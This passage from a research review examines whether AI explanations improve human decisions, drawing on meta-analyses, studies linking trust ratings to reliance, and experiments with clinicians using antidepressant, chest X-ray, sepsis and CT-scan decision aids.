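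For these reasons, Vaccaro and colleagues urge researchers to report completion time, financial cost and the practical consequences of different errors. They add that it may be worth keeping a person involved even when the AI is more accurate on average, if that person prevents rare but very serious errors. Fok and Weld would count faster or less expensive decisions, as well as more accurate ones, as complementary performance.

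Effort is harder to observe than time, so researchers often ask people to rate how mentally demanding the task was. Effort also affects whether people use an explanation at all. According to Raees and Papangelis, people weigh the effort of thinking about advice against the benefit of getting the answer right. For example, they are less likely to accept bad advice about an email to their boss than about the mood of a tweet. An experiment with nothing at stake may therefore underestimate how carefully people would read the same explanation at work.

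Designers can also force people to make this effort, for instance by having them commit to an answer before they see the advice. Raees and Papangelis list such "cognitive forcing" among the methods that improved reliance, but Fok and Weld warn that it can improve accuracy while slowing people down, demanding more effort and leaving them less satisfied. A study that measured only accuracy would miss these drawbacks.

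### Results across many experiments

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that explanations had improved team performance only in studies where the AI alone outperformed both the person and the best team. Because persuasion could produce that pattern, as the loan example shows, they ran experiments on three datasets with an AI about as accurate as the participants. People and the AI were more accurate together than either was alone, but explanations did not increase this gain. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

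Meta-analyses combine the results of many experiments, so they can detect effects that single studies miss. To compare results from different tasks, researchers often use Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 are small, medium and large.

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23). The combination tended to outperform both when people alone did better than the AI alone (g = 0.46), but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

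One experiment in the analysis used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. People working alone were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 73% for the AI alone and 69% for the two together. People working alone were 81% accurate at identifying birds, compared with 73% for the AI alone and 90% for the two together. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

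Explanations made no significant difference to these results, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to shift their attention elsewhere. This part of the analysis can't support a conclusion that strong, because it compares experiments that included explanations with others that didn't, and those experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. These differences could easily hide a small benefit.

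*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) provides a better test by using experiments that randomly assigned people to receive either advice alone or the same kind of advice with an explanation. Across the 7,706 participants in this comparison, explanations improved accuracy by g = 0.09 (95% CI 0.01 to 0.16). Explained advice improved accuracy by g = 0.52 compared with no advice, so most of the benefit probably came from the advice.

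In the loan example, officers' scores would have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, so an effect of 0.09 standard deviations would be a little over 1 point. Detecting it with 80% power would take more than 1,900 people per group. The 3-point gain used above is optimistic by comparison.

Even the overall effect of 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, based on problems such as unclear random assignment or excluding participants afterwards. The estimated effect was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect was 0.07 and no longer statistically significant. Haag also found no significant difference between feature attributions, examples and counterfactuals. However, the interval for counterfactuals ran from −0.26 to 0.21, so they could be somewhat helpful or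 somewhat harmful.

The analysis covers only classification tasks and does not compare people with the AI working alone, which limits what it can show about complementary performance. Some of the small gain could therefore come from people deferring more often to an AI that was better than they were.

People using newer AI systems still perform worse on average than either people alone or AI alone, whichever is better. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyze experiments involving generative AI. Their October 2026 release includes 420 papers. People with AI again outperformed people alone (g = 0.53) but underperformed the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most studies did not test the AI alone.

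This time, people gained more from the AI in experiments where it gave an explanation (p = .002). This seems to contradict the 2024 result, but both results compare different experiments. The researchers describe the new result as exploratory, and they tested many characteristics without correcting for multiple tests. Generative systems also often give reasons as part of their answers, so studies coded as having explanations may differ from the others in how people used the system. Haag's comparison is still better evidence of what an explanation adds, although it provides little evidence about conversations in which people can ask follow-up questions.

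### Explanations written by language models

*The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared language-model explanations with other kinds of support. In the first experiment, 27 students chose the missing panel in visual puzzles. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed when they saw the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 when they saw the explanation. Some of that rise could come from looking at the puzzle a third time, because the experiment had no comparison group that reconsidered its answers without an explanation.

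In two further experiments, separate groups of 20 students answered ten questions each. One experiment used the visual puzzles and the other used logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI was always right on six and wrong on four.

| Support | Accuracy on puzzles | Accuracy on LSAT questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | Not tested |
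| AI's answer | 53.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and language-model explanation | 57.0% | 72.5% |
| Answer and heatmap | 55.0% | Not tested |
| Answer and expert-written explanation | Not tested | 55.5% |
| Answer and stated probabilities | 60.5% | 47.0% |
| AI alone | 60% | 60% |

On the puzzles, the researchers also measured error recovery, or how often people found the right answer when the AI's was wrong. People recovered 16.2% of the time with language-model explanations, compared with 37.5% when they saw the probability the AI gave to each option. The first version of the paper presented this as evidence that explanations "substantially suppress" people's ability to recover from the AI's errors.

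Cohen and colleagues withdrew that claim in the revised version. In the new analysis, recovery did not differ significantly across conditions (p = .055). They changed the title to *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* and now conclude that no single kind of support was consistently best. The revision was justified. In the first version, recovery and overall accuracy had the same test statistic, which suggests a mistake, and the comparison included a sixth "group" that the researchers had constructed from existing participants' answers.

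The difference could still be real. With only 20 people per condition and four wrong answers each, the two percentages represent 13 and 30 successes out of 80, and a p-value of .055 doesn't show that the conditions were equal. But Cohen and colleagues used a different AI model for the language-model explanations than for the probabilities, and selected the ten puzzles separately for each condition. People may have recovered more often with probabilities because the puzzles that fooled the model used in that condition were easier for them. The probabilities may also have pointed to a good second choice, which would help in a puzzle with eight options.

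The LSAT result is stronger evidence that explanations can improve decisions. Adding language-model explanations to the AI's answers raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points. People agreed with the AI on 89.2% of the questions it got right, up from 62.5%, and recovered from 47.5% of its errors, up from 27.5%. If the explanations had only made people more likely to agree with the AI, people would have recovered from fewer of its errors.

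These participants scored 72.5%, which also beat the AI's 60%. The experiment did not strictly establish complementary performance because no group worked alone, but unaided students were unlikely to have scored above 72.5% when those with the AI's answer scored 48.5%. The larger uncertainty is whether the result would hold beyond these ten questions and one model's explanations of them.

An explanation's effect can depend on its wording as well as on the task. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of 80 people who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The proportion was similar with neutral explanations but lower with explanations designed to be persuasive. The analysis was exploratory, and some people may have beaten the AI by luck, but it suggests that two explanations of the same prediction can have different effects.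 A result for "language-model explanations" in general may therefore mean little.

### When people can check the answer

Fok and Weld argue that results are mixed because an explanation leads to complementary performance only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer, and that understanding how the AI reached the answer is not enough.

A maze shows how an explanation can help a person check an AI's answer. The answer is that a path to the exit exists, and the explanation is the path itself, highlighted. Finding a path may take a long time, but tracing the highlighted one with a finger is quick, so a correct answer saves effort. If the highlighted path runs through a wall, the person can ignore the AI and solve the maze alone, so the error does little damage.

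Explanations that let people check an AI's answers can improve decisions even if the AI is poor. Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies 80% of images correctly and an AI that classifies only 10% correctly. If the explanations always let the person tell whether the AI is right, the person accepts the AI's correct answers, which cover 10% of the images, and correctly classifies 80% of the remaining 90%. Total accuracy is 10% + 72% = 82%, higher than either achieves alone.

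Most explanations in XAI studies don't allow this kind of check. Suppose an AI rates a film review as positive and highlights praise for the special effects. The highlight doesn't show whether the rating is right, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. But if the question is where Einstein was born, highlighting the sentence with the answer in a trusted source lets the reader check it. This may be one reason Haag found no clear difference between types of explanation, since the type doesn't determine whether someone can use an explanation to check the answer.

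Nobody can check in advance whether a loan applicant will repay, but a bar chart explaining the model's prediction can show that it recorded zero years of credit for someone with a long credit history. Fok and Weld accept that explanations sometimes expose a serious flaw like this, but expect it to be rare. Even with the flaw, the AI's answer may be right, and the loan officer still has to judge the application from scratch, so the explanation saves no time.

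To support their argument, they list 29 results from earlier studies. All five in which the explanation allowed verification showed complementary performance. Of the other 24, 21 did not show it, and in the remaining three, advice and confidence scores worked without explanations.

Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, which weakens this evidence. The tasks also differed. The five successes involved solving mazes or answering questions, whereas many of the failures involved predicting uncertain outcomes, such as whether a defendant would reoffend. People might have done badly on those tasks with any explanation.

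Cohen and colleagues' LSAT result also does not fit the theory neatly. Verification is a plausible reason for the gain, since readers can compare a written argument with the question. But Fok and Weld had classified written rationales for logical reasoning as not allowing verification, based on Bansal and colleagues' experiment. Either the newer explanations were easier to check or the original classification was wrong. The prompt in the LSAT study asked the model to comment on every answer option, which may have helped. Fok and Weld predicted that someone choosing the nearest of three exits would benefit from seeing the shortest path to each one, but not from seeing only the path to the AI's choice.

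Explanations can also improve decisions without helping people check the answer. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzes an experiment on detecting deceptive text, one of the tasks on Fok and Weld's list of failures, and finds that all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's accuracy. In a second experiment, on judging the sentiment of a text, explanations added little information that people didn't already have, so there was little room for improvement. These results suggest that an explanation has to tell people something useful they would otherwise miss, which is a weaker condition than letting them verify the answer. An explanation that meets this condition may improve people's decisions, but not enough for them to outperform the AI.

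A fair test of the verifiability argument would require classifying the explanations before the experiment, for example by having independent judges rate how easily people can check an answer with each one. Researchers could then vary the explanation while keeping the task and the advice the same. If Fok and Weld are right, explanations with higher ratings should help people accept right answers and reject wrong ones in less time than it takes to solve the problem alone.

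## How well self-reports predict behavior

Scoring people's decisions takes far more work than handing out a questionnaire, so self-reported ratings would be useful if they predicted behavior. Whether they do depends on which behavior researchers want to predict. For example, a bank might want to know which loan officers will follow its model, or which of two explanations will lead to better decisions. Ratings could help predict one of these but not the other.

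### Do trusting people follow more advice?

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies of automation that measured both people's trust and their dependence, meaning how much they used a system or followed its recommendations. The average correlation between the two across people was quite low. An earlier review in Patton's doctoral thesis, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (2023), covered 14 articles and found an average correlation of 0.15. At that level, trust accounts for about 2% of the variation in dependence (0.15 squared). If both measures follow bell curves, the more trusting of two people would depend more on the automation about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if trust made no difference.

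The average is approximate. The thesis gives 0.13 elsewhere, and weighting its 25 correlations by sample size gives 0.16, with half of the total weight coming from one article. The correlations range from −0.23 to 0.71, but the highest is based on only six people, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.97. These results don't suggest a strong relationship, although the review covers automation in general, not systems that explain themselves.

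In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) found a stronger relationship between self-reports and behavior among 208 people who checked facts with the help of a language model. For each of eight claims, participants saw the AI's verdict and its certainty. Two of the three groups also saw a written explanation, and everyone could open the two documents behind the verdict. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. After the last claim, they filled in a trust questionnaire.

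People who reported more trust followed more of the AI's predictions (r = 0.425, 18% of the variance). Trust correlated more weakly with how often people said they had used the explanation (r = 0.26, about 7% of the variance), and negatively with how often they said they had used the evidence (r = −0.29).

The result for explanations compares one self-report with another, and people's reports of what they used are questionable. People in the third group reported using the explanation for 34% of claims, even though it only repeated the verdict and the certainty. As with TAIGHA, people answered the trust questions after making their decisions, which may have inflated the correlation between reported trust and following the AI.

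Warren and colleagues also report that trust and following the AI were negatively correlated within each group (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). These figures are incompatible with an overall correlation of 0.425, since the groups barely differed in trust or in how often they followed the AI. The three figures average −0.29, the same as the overall correlation between trust and use of the evidence, so they may be mislabeled.

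*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports the same correlations from the same participants, so it does not independently confirm them. It renames the construct from trust to "subjective reliance" because the questionnaire covers people's beliefs about the system and their intentions to use it. Intentions should predict behavior better than a general attitude does, which may be one reason this correlation is higher than Patton's average.

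*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a US Army study, found no significant relationship between self-reported trust in automation and use of it. Seventeen military aviators completed four five-minute trials in a simulator, each with four simultaneous tasks. They could hand any task to the automation, and the software sometimes prompted them to do so. After each trial, they answered Jian and colleagues' trust scale. Neither these scores nor the aviators' general tendency to trust automation significantly predicted how long they kept the automation on. A 10% increase in use was associated with about one more point on the task score.

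With 17 people, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. Repeated trials make the study somewhat more sensitive, but it still can't rule out a correlation of 0.15, or even one as high as Warren and colleagues found. The study is better evidence that trust didn't dominate the aviators' decisions than that trust had no effect.

### Do preferred explanations lead to better decisions?

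In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) used photographs of meals to test whether explanations with better ratings also produce better decisions. A simulated AI judged whether each meal's fat content was above a given percentage, and it was right 75% of the time. One kind of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognized.

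In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decisions. Buçinca and colleagues call this a proxy task because it stands in for the decision users would actually make. In the second experiment, 102 people judged the meals themselves, and 65 of them received recommendations with explanations. Everyone who saw explanations saw one kind in each half of the session.

| Task | Measure | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
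|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI | Trust, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Predicting the AI | Share who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Predicting the AI | Accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Judging the meals | Trust, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Judging the meals | Share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Judging the meals | Accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Judging the meals | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

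People's preferences reversed when the task changed. In the real task, they also caught more of the AI's mistakes with the explanation they trusted less. The prediction test would not have shown this advantage, because people's accuracy on it was the same with both kinds of explanation. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with nearly the same setup and got the same main results.

The researchers suspect that effort caused the reversal. People who predicted the AI's decisions had to study the explanations, and they preferred the similar meals, which they found less demanding. People who judged the meals themselves could skip the ingredient list and accept the recommendation. In a third study, 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, which probably made them pay more attention, and eight of them preferred the similar meals. That fits the theory, but these participants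 were mostly graduate students, who may have had different preferences anyway.

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that ratings did not predict performance, but the mismatch occurred only when the AI was wrong. Across all the meals, accuracy did not differ significantly between explanations that used similar meals (about 74%) and those that used ingredient lists (73%). People trusted the AI more with explanations than without them (3.56 compared with 3.17) and were also more accurate (74% compared with 68%), so ratings pointed in the right direction for that comparison. A designer could have learned from the ratings that explanations helped, but not which kind was safer when the AI was wrong.

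Ratings also diverged from behavior in other studies. In *Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025), people judged whether two- and three-dimensional images lined up correctly. Explanations raised their ratings of trust and helpfulness but did not improve their accuracy, which was 68% with explanations and 71% without. The drop may be due to chance.

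Participants in *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) were most satisfied with rule-based explanations, but explanations based on feature importance were the ones that significantly changed how much people agreed with the AI. They lowered agreement in the group with a less accurate system. In the fact-checking study, people rated the two kinds of written explanation 3.80 and 3.88 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 3.32 for the repeated verdict, but the three groups did not differ significantly in how often they followed the AI's advice.

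Designers can raise trust in a model by hiding its faults. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more with misleading explanations than with truthful ones that revealed the bias. A team that chose explanations by their trust scores would have picked the misleading ones.

### Feeling that one understands

People's sense of their own understanding has a similarly weak record of predicting behavior. Hase and Bansal, for example, did not find that people's ratings of explanations predicted how much the explanations helped them anticipate a model's output.

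Decisions can also improve without any clear change in how well people feel they understand. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) asked 272 people to judge whether each of 40 individuals earned more than $80,000 a year. One group worked alone, and the other four had help from an AI that was right 80% of the time.

| What people saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
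| AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction and the AI's accuracy for similar individuals | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working alone. Afterwards, participants who had used the AI rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed that they were confident they knew how it made its suggestions. These ratings showed no significant differences between the groups.

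In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) apply the results of this experiment to clinical practice and suggest that people learn when to rely on an AI through exposure rather than explanation. The experiment can't support that conclusion. Neither a confidence score nor an accuracy rate describes how an AI makes its suggestions, so people had little reason to agree more with that statement. Asking them whether they knew when the AI was likely to be wrong would have been a fairer test.

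The statistical test for felt understanding was also weak. It estimated the differences between groups for people who got every answer wrong, although people averaged about 80% correct. The standard errors were 57 to 86 points on a 100-point scale, so the test could hardly have detected any difference.

In the same analysis, participants' group, accuracy, age and practice score together explained only 2.6% of the variation in felt understanding. The correlation between accuracy and felt understanding was therefore at most about 0.16 in either direction. People who made better decisions with the AI were not noticeably more likely to feel they knew how it worked.

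In *Beyond Predictions*, when the AI was wrong but confident, people who saw information about similar individuals were more likely to follow its advice than people who saw only the predictions. They were somewhat less likely to follow it than people who saw confidence scores, but that difference was not significant. Gurney and colleagues describe the information about similar individuals as especially valuable in such cases, but these results don't show that.

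*Information That Matters* (2024) cites earlier studies in which people's reported understanding fell as their actual understanding rose, probably because they had become aware of what they didn't know. In its own study of algorithmic decisions, most participants reported no change in their understanding after asking questions about the system, while six felt they understood it less and four felt they understood it more. Nine became more confident in their decisions. A lower rating of understanding can therefore be a sign that an explanation has corrected someone's overconfidence.

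### Why the correlations are low

Part of the reason is random error, which shrinks the correlation between any two measures. The usual formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the rating × reliability of the behavior).

Suppose loan officers' trust in the bank's model has a true correlation of 0.50 with their tendency to follow it. The trust questionnaire has a reliability of 0.90, but the behavioral record has a reliability of only 0.50, because it covers just eight applications and an officer's agreement with the model depends heavily on which applications come up. The observed correlation would be 0.50 × √(0.90 × 0.50), or about 0.34. With 32 similar applications, the reliability of the behavioral record would rise to 0.80 and the observed correlation to about 0.42.

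Researchers who observe too few decisions can therefore find a weak relationship even with an excellent questionnaire. But random error is unlikely to explain all of the weakness. If reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.50 were typical of the studies in Patton's review, correcting for them would raise the average correlation from 0.15 to only about 0.22.

Another reason is that trust questionnaires usually measure trust in a system as a whole, whereas people decide whether to rely on it case by case. The Army aviators chose to hand over resource management in 59 of 68 trials, but communications in only 25. One trust score for the whole trial can't account for this difference.

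*Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) found that general trust in AI was associated with people's intention to rely on financial advice, with a standardized coefficient of 0.227. The coefficient fell to 0.053 when the researchers controlled for how people judged the particular advice they received. The study measured intentions, so general trust might predict actual reliance even less well.

The kind of trust researchers ask about may also matter. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a study of conversational AI, trust in the system's competence was the only dimension of trust that significantly predicted reliance. The effect was modest (0.209, p = .040), and because the researchers tested several dimensions, it could be a chance finding.

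Differences between people also poorly predict changes within one person. Suppose the bank corrects how its model handles missing credit records, and three officers rate their trust from 1 to 7 before and after.

| Officer | Trust before | Advice followed before | Trust after | Advice followed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 70% | 3 | 80% |
| B | 4 | 50% | 5 | 60% |
| C | 6 | 30% | 7 | 40% |

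Each officer's trust rises by one point, and they each follow the model's advice 10 percentage points more often. Yet at both times, the officers who trust the model most follow it least, perhaps because they are also the most experienced and trust their own judgment even more. Trust and reliance therefore have a correlation of −1 across officers, even though both rise over time for every officer.

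Patton's average includes only correlations across people. When researchers made the automation more reliable, trust and dependence both tended to increase, though Patton and Wickens found that trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence. Most studies of explanations also compare conditions, so an explanation could raise both trust and reliance even if the correlation between them across people is low.

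Whether people use automation also depends on factors other than trust, particularly self-confidence. Patton describes earlier research in which people tended to use automation when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves. In Patton's own experiments on managing a warehouse and detecting hostile ships, people also used the automation more when their trust was high relative to their self-confidence. An officer who rates their trust in the model 6 out of 7 and in their own judgment 7 may therefore follow the model less than a beginner who rates them 4 and 2.

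Asking people about their self-confidence should make their reliance easier to predict, but it won't show whether that reliance is appropriate. A beginner, for example, might be better at judging loans than they think. Patton cites a study by Riley in which people's accuracy without help was unrelated to how much they used the automation.

Workload can also affect reliance. The Army aviators were more likely to accept a prompt to use the automation when they reported a higher workload, whatever their trust scores. Reliance also depends on the available alternatives. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they had little trust in AI because of its invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but they relied on it heavily. The researchers attribute this partly to social barriers that discouraged students from turning to human experts.

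Even if trust predicted reliance perfectly, it might not predict performance. In the earlier loan example, an officer who follows the model more often, but is no better at choosing when to follow it, performs better only if the model is more accurate than the officer. The correlation between trust and performance therefore depends on how good the AI is, so researchers can't assume that a correlation found with one system holds for another.

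### The case for measuring trust anyway

One could argue that trust is an attitude and is worth measuring even when it doesn't match behavior. Scharowski (2024), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers create confusion when they treat trust and behavior as one construct. For example, Lai and Tan defined trust as the percentage of cases in which people follow a machine's prediction. Under that definition, researchers could never find that a person follows a system without trusting it.

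Patton argues that distrust matters even when an operator has to depend on a system, because the operator may feel more stress and keep checking it, which takes attention away from other tasks. A colleague who trusts the system could use it just as often and find the job easier, so counting how often each of them used it would not distinguish the two.

Some of that difference may be visible in where people look. In Patton's review, people who trusted automation more tended to spend less time monitoring it, with an average correlation of −0.31 across three correlations. Patton suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioral measure of trust. This is reasonable, but the three correlations come from only two articles, with 35 and six participants.

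The reply is convincing as a defense of trust questionnaires, but it doesn't justify using them to make claims about behavior. An increase in reported trust after an explanation is evidence about people's attitudes. To claim that the explanation will make people rely on the system more, or more wisely, researchers have to observe what people do. If defenders of a questionnaire never count a low correlation with behavior against it, they also can't treat a high one as strong evidence that it is valid, so they need other evidence.

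Ratings are still useful when researchers want to measure the experience itself, such as whether a tool leaves nurses feeling anxious or overwhelmed. They can also help researchers detect differences in quality between systems, since making automation more reliable changed trust more than behavior. People's comments can help explain a behavioral result. Simulator records showed that aviators rarely handed over communications, but only the aviators could explain why. In the fact-checking study, some people wrote that they had spotted errors in the AI's logic by reading its explanations, which would be hard to tell from their choices alone.

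Researchers are more likely to predict behavior from ratings if they ask about the specific advice, ask before the final decision, and measure self-confidence as well as trust. They should also record enough decisions for each person and check the prediction in a pilot study with the intended users. They can't safely choose between explanations on ratings alone. In Buçinca and colleagues' real task, doing so would have meant dropping the explanation with which people caught more of the AI's mistakes.

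## Studies with clinicians and other experts

Most people in the experiments so far, including those who judged the fat content of photographed meals, had no training in the task. Trained experts such as clinicians, factory inspectors and fraud analysts can check a recommendation against what they know, and they answer for the outcome in their real work. They are also few, and their time is expensive. *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (2025), a study of prostate cancer diagnosis, notes that very few researchers have tested AI assistance with domain experts in real clinical decisions.

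Experts don't always catch bad AI advice, and they also reject a lot of good advice. Still, there is good reason to expect them to do better with explanations than non-experts. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the researcher Orson Xu points out that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind, checks the AI against it, and so catches bad explanations. A non-expert may use the same explanation to form an initial opinion.

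### Wrong advice about antidepressants

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 US clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician made five choices alone and 12 with a recommendation presented as coming from a machine-learning model. The researchers had simulated these recommendations and made a third of them wrong. They scored the choices using ratings from five experienced specialists, who had rated 24 drugs for each patient as 0 (worst), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best), so "accuracy" means agreement with those specialists.

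Clinicians knew enough to catch the mistakes. For example, recommending venlafaxine for a patient with hypertensive heart disease was wrong because the drug is less preferred for that condition under published guidelines.

Some recommendations came with no explanation, and some came with a placebo explanation stating that they were "based on patients' ICD-9 codes" (standard codes for diagnoses). Others came with a list of four features of the patient's history that had contributed to the prediction, or with relevant prescribing rules, such as favoring sedating drugs for people with insomnia.

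| Explanation | Score with right advice | Score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Patient features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians averaged 0.357 alone and 0.356 with recommendations, although the recommendations by themselves would have scored 0.667. Correct recommendations raised the clinicians' score only to 0.384, which was not a significant gain, but incorrect ones significantly lowered it to 0.299.

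The experiment by Jacobs and colleagues is good evidence that wrong advice did harm, but not that listing features made it worse. They warn about feature explanations in particular because wrong advice with those explanations led to significantly lower scores than no advice. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice. Average scores for the same wrong advice with and without the explanation differed by only 0.036, and each average has a margin of error of about 0.05.

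The clinicians' ratings would not have revealed the harm. Their confidence stayed between 3.57 and 3.70 out of 5 regardless of what they were shown. When the recommendations were wrong, the clinicians scored lowest with feature explanations but rated those recommendations the most useful, although the usefulness ratings did not differ significantly.

Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning followed only 5% of recommendations, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity. Yet clinicians with more familiarity gave higher ratings of usefulness and were less accurate. This odd pattern raises doubts about how carefully some participants worked. The researchers recruited participants through social media over two days and paid each a $20 gift card.

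### Deliberately biased models

The mistakes in that experiment were isolated, but a model can also make the same mistake for a whole group of patients. Regulators have suggested explanations as a safeguard, and Jabbour and colleagues tested that safeguard in 2023 with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

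Each clinician was asked to diagnose two patients alone and six with predictions from an AI. Three predictions came from a standard model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw explanations, which highlighted areas on the X-ray. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations clearly showed that the biased models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

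Without the AI, clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the loss, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. This range is consistent with explanations making the loss slightly worse or reversing more than half of it. The researchers concluded that explanations did not mitigate the harm, but a more accurate conclusion is that the study found no clear evidence that they did.

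One reason these explanations might not help is that a highlight on the patient's bones gives only a clue about the model. The clinician has to notice it, realize that bone density is irrelevant to the diagnosis, discard the prediction and then diagnose the patient unaided. Fok and Weld would expect this kind of explanation to fail because it does not let anyone verify the answer.

Half the predictions in the experiment were biased, which would be an alarming share in a hospital. Based on the gains and losses from predictions shown without explanations, the AI would improve average accuracy as long as fewer than about one prediction in five was biased. But average accuracy is a poor way to judge such a model. If the bias affected only its predictions for patients over 80, those patients would bear the whole loss while everyone else benefited, so researchers should report accuracy for the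 affected group separately.

### Doctors who negotiate

A diagnosis can later be confirmed, but in intensive care nobody may ever know whether another treatment would have been better, and doctors can change course within hours. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) examines such treatment decisions using a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

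Twenty-four intensive-care clinicians each treated four patients from real hospital records while thinking aloud. They treated the first patient without AI and the second with a written recommendation. For the third, they also saw a chart of the five features that most influenced how the model classified the patient. For the fourth, they saw a chart that compared five possible treatments and showed how often earlier clinicians had chosen them.

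The clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the feature chart than with text alone. Growing familiarity with the AI could explain some of this rise, since everyone saw the versions in the same order. Their decisions changed little. They chose the AI's treatment about 42% of the time whichever version they saw, compared with 33% when they had not seen its advice. With 24 decisions per version, that is about ten matches instead of eight.

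The clinicians' comments while deciding were more informative. Seven ignored the AI throughout, two always accepted at least part of its advice, and three either accepted a recommendation in full or rejected it. The other twelve accepted some parts of a recommendation and changed or postponed others, which Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiation.

One clinician had no strong objection to a recommended vasopressor but would have given fluids first and added the drug within a couple of hours if the patient did not respond. A measure that counts only full matches with the AI's recommendation would record this as a rejection. Another clinician agreed with the AI that a patient needed fluids and was happy to let it decide how much. Clinicians in the study could only choose to increase, decrease or not change each treatment, so the recorded decision could not show the AI's influence on the amount.

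The AI may also have changed doctors' decisions without persuading them to follow its advice. Their choices fully matched the usual choice of senior physicians 63% of the time without the AI and 50% with it. Of the 36 decisions with AI that differed from the usual choice, only six fully matched the AI's advice. These differences were not statistically significant, but they suggest why a simple agreement rate can miss an effect. Researchers could instead record the choice of treatment, the dose and the timing separately, and use the weight of advice to measure how far doctors shifted the dose toward the AI's recommendation.

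Experts also found faults that a rating would not have revealed. The model had sorted fluid doses into five levels, one of which was 75 milliliters over four hours. A clinician compared this to "sprinkling water on her". Eleven participants wanted to gather information that the AI lacked, such as by using ultrasound or raising the patient's legs to see how the circulation responded.

Explanations sometimes gave the clinicians more work. One clinician assumed that a recommendation was based on the pressure in a large vein, but the chart pointed to a blood test, and the clinician spent effort guessing why. Participants rated cases as more difficult with the treatment comparison than without AI. The added difficulty could be a drawback or a sign that they were considering more possibilities, and the rating alone doesn't show which.

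The researchers chose moments when the AI disagreed with what most clinicians had done. That was a sensible way to observe conflict, but the 42% does not indicate how often doctors would agree with the model on an ordinary shift.

### Brain scans with annotations

Scans for bleeding inside the skull have clearer answers. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) had 125 radiologists, other physicians and trainees from ten countries read 50 head CT scans. They read every scan in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with the AI's prediction, and once with the prediction and annotations on the scan.

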